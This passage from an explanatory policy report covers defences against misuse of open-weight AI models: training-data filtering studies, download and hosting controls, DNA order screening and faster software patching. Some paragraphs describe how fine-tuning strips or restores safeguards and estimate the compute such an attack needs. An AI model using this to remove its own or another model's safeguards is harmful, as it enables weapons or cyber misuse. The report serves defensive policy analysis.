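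Many companies oppose a ban on open weights. More than 70, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A ban in one country would also leave foreign models available there. Mandatory testing is easier to defend because developers could still release models that pass.

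### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after it has learned the dangerous material. *Data filtering* removes that material before training, so the model has less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to uncover.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the effect of removing text related to biological threats from the training data of language models. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. One filter searched for suspicious terms, and a small AI model then classified the flagged documents. The models trained on filtered data performed much worse on the topics the researchers used as a stand-in for dangerous biology, but no worse on unrelated tasks.

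The researchers then tried to fill the gap in the filtered models' knowledge by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 steps of this training on up to 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps, and the filtered models outperformed the best of them by more than a factor of ten.

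This raises the cost of an attack, but from a low starting point. By the 6 × *N* × *D* rule, the largest amount of fine-tuning in the study took:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One H100 could do that in about nine hours. Anthropic used about 250 times as many chip-hours to alter GLM-5.3, though that model is far larger. The study therefore doesn't show that filtering would withstand a well-funded group.

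*Deep Ignorance* also reports that the models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. More filtering would not prevent this. Filtering therefore helps most when the information is hard to find elsewhere, and the researchers recommend combining it with other defences.

### What later studies add

Developers may be able to make filtering more durable. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on filtered data while regularly adding steps that made it worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical writing as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much of it in fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone. That is a large gain, but the model was very small, and predicting medical text is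 very different from helping someone make a weapon.

Whether filtering works as well on large models matters more for policy. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. That is encouraging, though the leading open models are hundreds of times larger than those tested.

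The protein study tests whether the same holds for specialised biological models, which can be dangerous even when they are trained with too little compute to reach the thresholds. Some developers already filter the training data for these models. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some abilities that could be misused. But nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so this doesn't show how much protection the filter gave. The protein study allows that comparison by training models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering and measuring how much compute it takes to restore the lost ability.

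The best evidence on hacking comes from a commercial release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about three trillion parameters. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot, removed cyber-related material from the model's training while trying to keep its general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified the figures. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which may be why filtering made only a modest difference.

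Filtering also removes knowledge that honest researchers need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the developer of a closed model could give the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered model on the removed material, without training a new model from scratch. A developer of open models could similarly publish only the filtered weights.

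Governments could also use the technique to suppress information they dislike. *Position* (2026), an essay on how alignment methods could serve censors, warns that someone who filters a public dataset can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. Developers could reduce this risk by publishing the kinds of material they remove, though a detailed list of dangerous documents would help an attacker.

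Of these measures, only filtering still works when someone runs the model on a home computer that no company can monitor. It covers only models whose developers chose to use it, and it cannot change models already released.

### What hosts can do after release

Model-sharing sites can make users give a name, explain their purpose or accept conditions before downloading a model, and Hugging Face already lets developers restrict downloads in this way. A site could also give security teams a model weeks before everyone else. With these controls, the site would know who had downloaded the model, but not who they had passed it on to.

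A site can also take a model down. This would work best for a newly altered version with weakened safeguards, before many people have found it. Taking down a popular model after a month would mostly inconvenience newcomers, because copies would remain on private computers and other sites.

Commercial hosts can do more because they handle every request. In September 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used its closed Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News reports that the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The host of an open model could do the same if it kept suitable records.

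A government could require hosts to verify their customers, keep records of suspicious requests for a fixed period and report the most serious ones. American hosts must obey American law even when they run Chinese models, so this duty would partly make up for the government's lack of influence over foreign developers. The Manhattan Institute notes that competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, which leaves little money for monitoring, so the duty would have to apply to every host.

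A host that kept only flagged requests would protect most customers' privacy, though its software would still have to scan every request. A customer who wants to avoid scrutiny can instead download the model and run it on rented or private machines.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who gets a virus design from a model still has to make the virus. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, which may notice a dangerous order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that a company compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. The check works the same way whether the design came from a closed model, a home computer or a textbook.

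Many large DNA companies screen orders voluntarily. In the United States, a framework from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2024) made buying from companies that screen a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. A new policy replaced that framework on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of that funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

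The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. They may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. People who own their AI chips pose a similar problem, since in both cases no outside supplier sees each job.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt, and suppliers that serve only them don't have to screen. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would address this gap. The House bill, introduced on 31 August 2026, was still in committee according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Support is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and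 Microsoft AI among the signatories of an open letter in favour, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

Britain has issued guidance on screening DNA orders and is considering a law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in the EU and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. But about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count, and a buyer could avoid screening by finding just one careless supplier.

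In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Because up to a fifth might still not do so, they also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. Screening software compares orders with known dangers, so it may not recognise a new sequence that an AI model designed. NTI wants the government to test the software against such sequences. Screening also does nothing about chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

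### Repairing software faster

An attacker can use a software flaw only on machines where it has not been fixed. The developer of a capable model can help by finding flaws and warning the people responsible for the software before releasing the model, as Z.ai did before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Thinking Machines Lab treats fixing flaws early as the first layer of defence against misuse of open models. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike have already found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

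After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to write and test an update, and users have to install it. Faster updates would reduce the danger from attacks like GLM-5.3's on Firefox. Automatic updates work well for browsers, but a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of most software and connected devices sold in the EU to repair flaws and provide security updates. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, makers have had to report since September 2026 any flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of the other duties begin in December 2027. In the United States, a 2021 directive set deadlines for civilian federal agencies to repair flaws known to be in use by attackers, but it did not bind private companies. Neither measure depends on which AI model an attacker used or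 where it ran. Neither protects old devices that their makers no longer support, or private users who never install updates.
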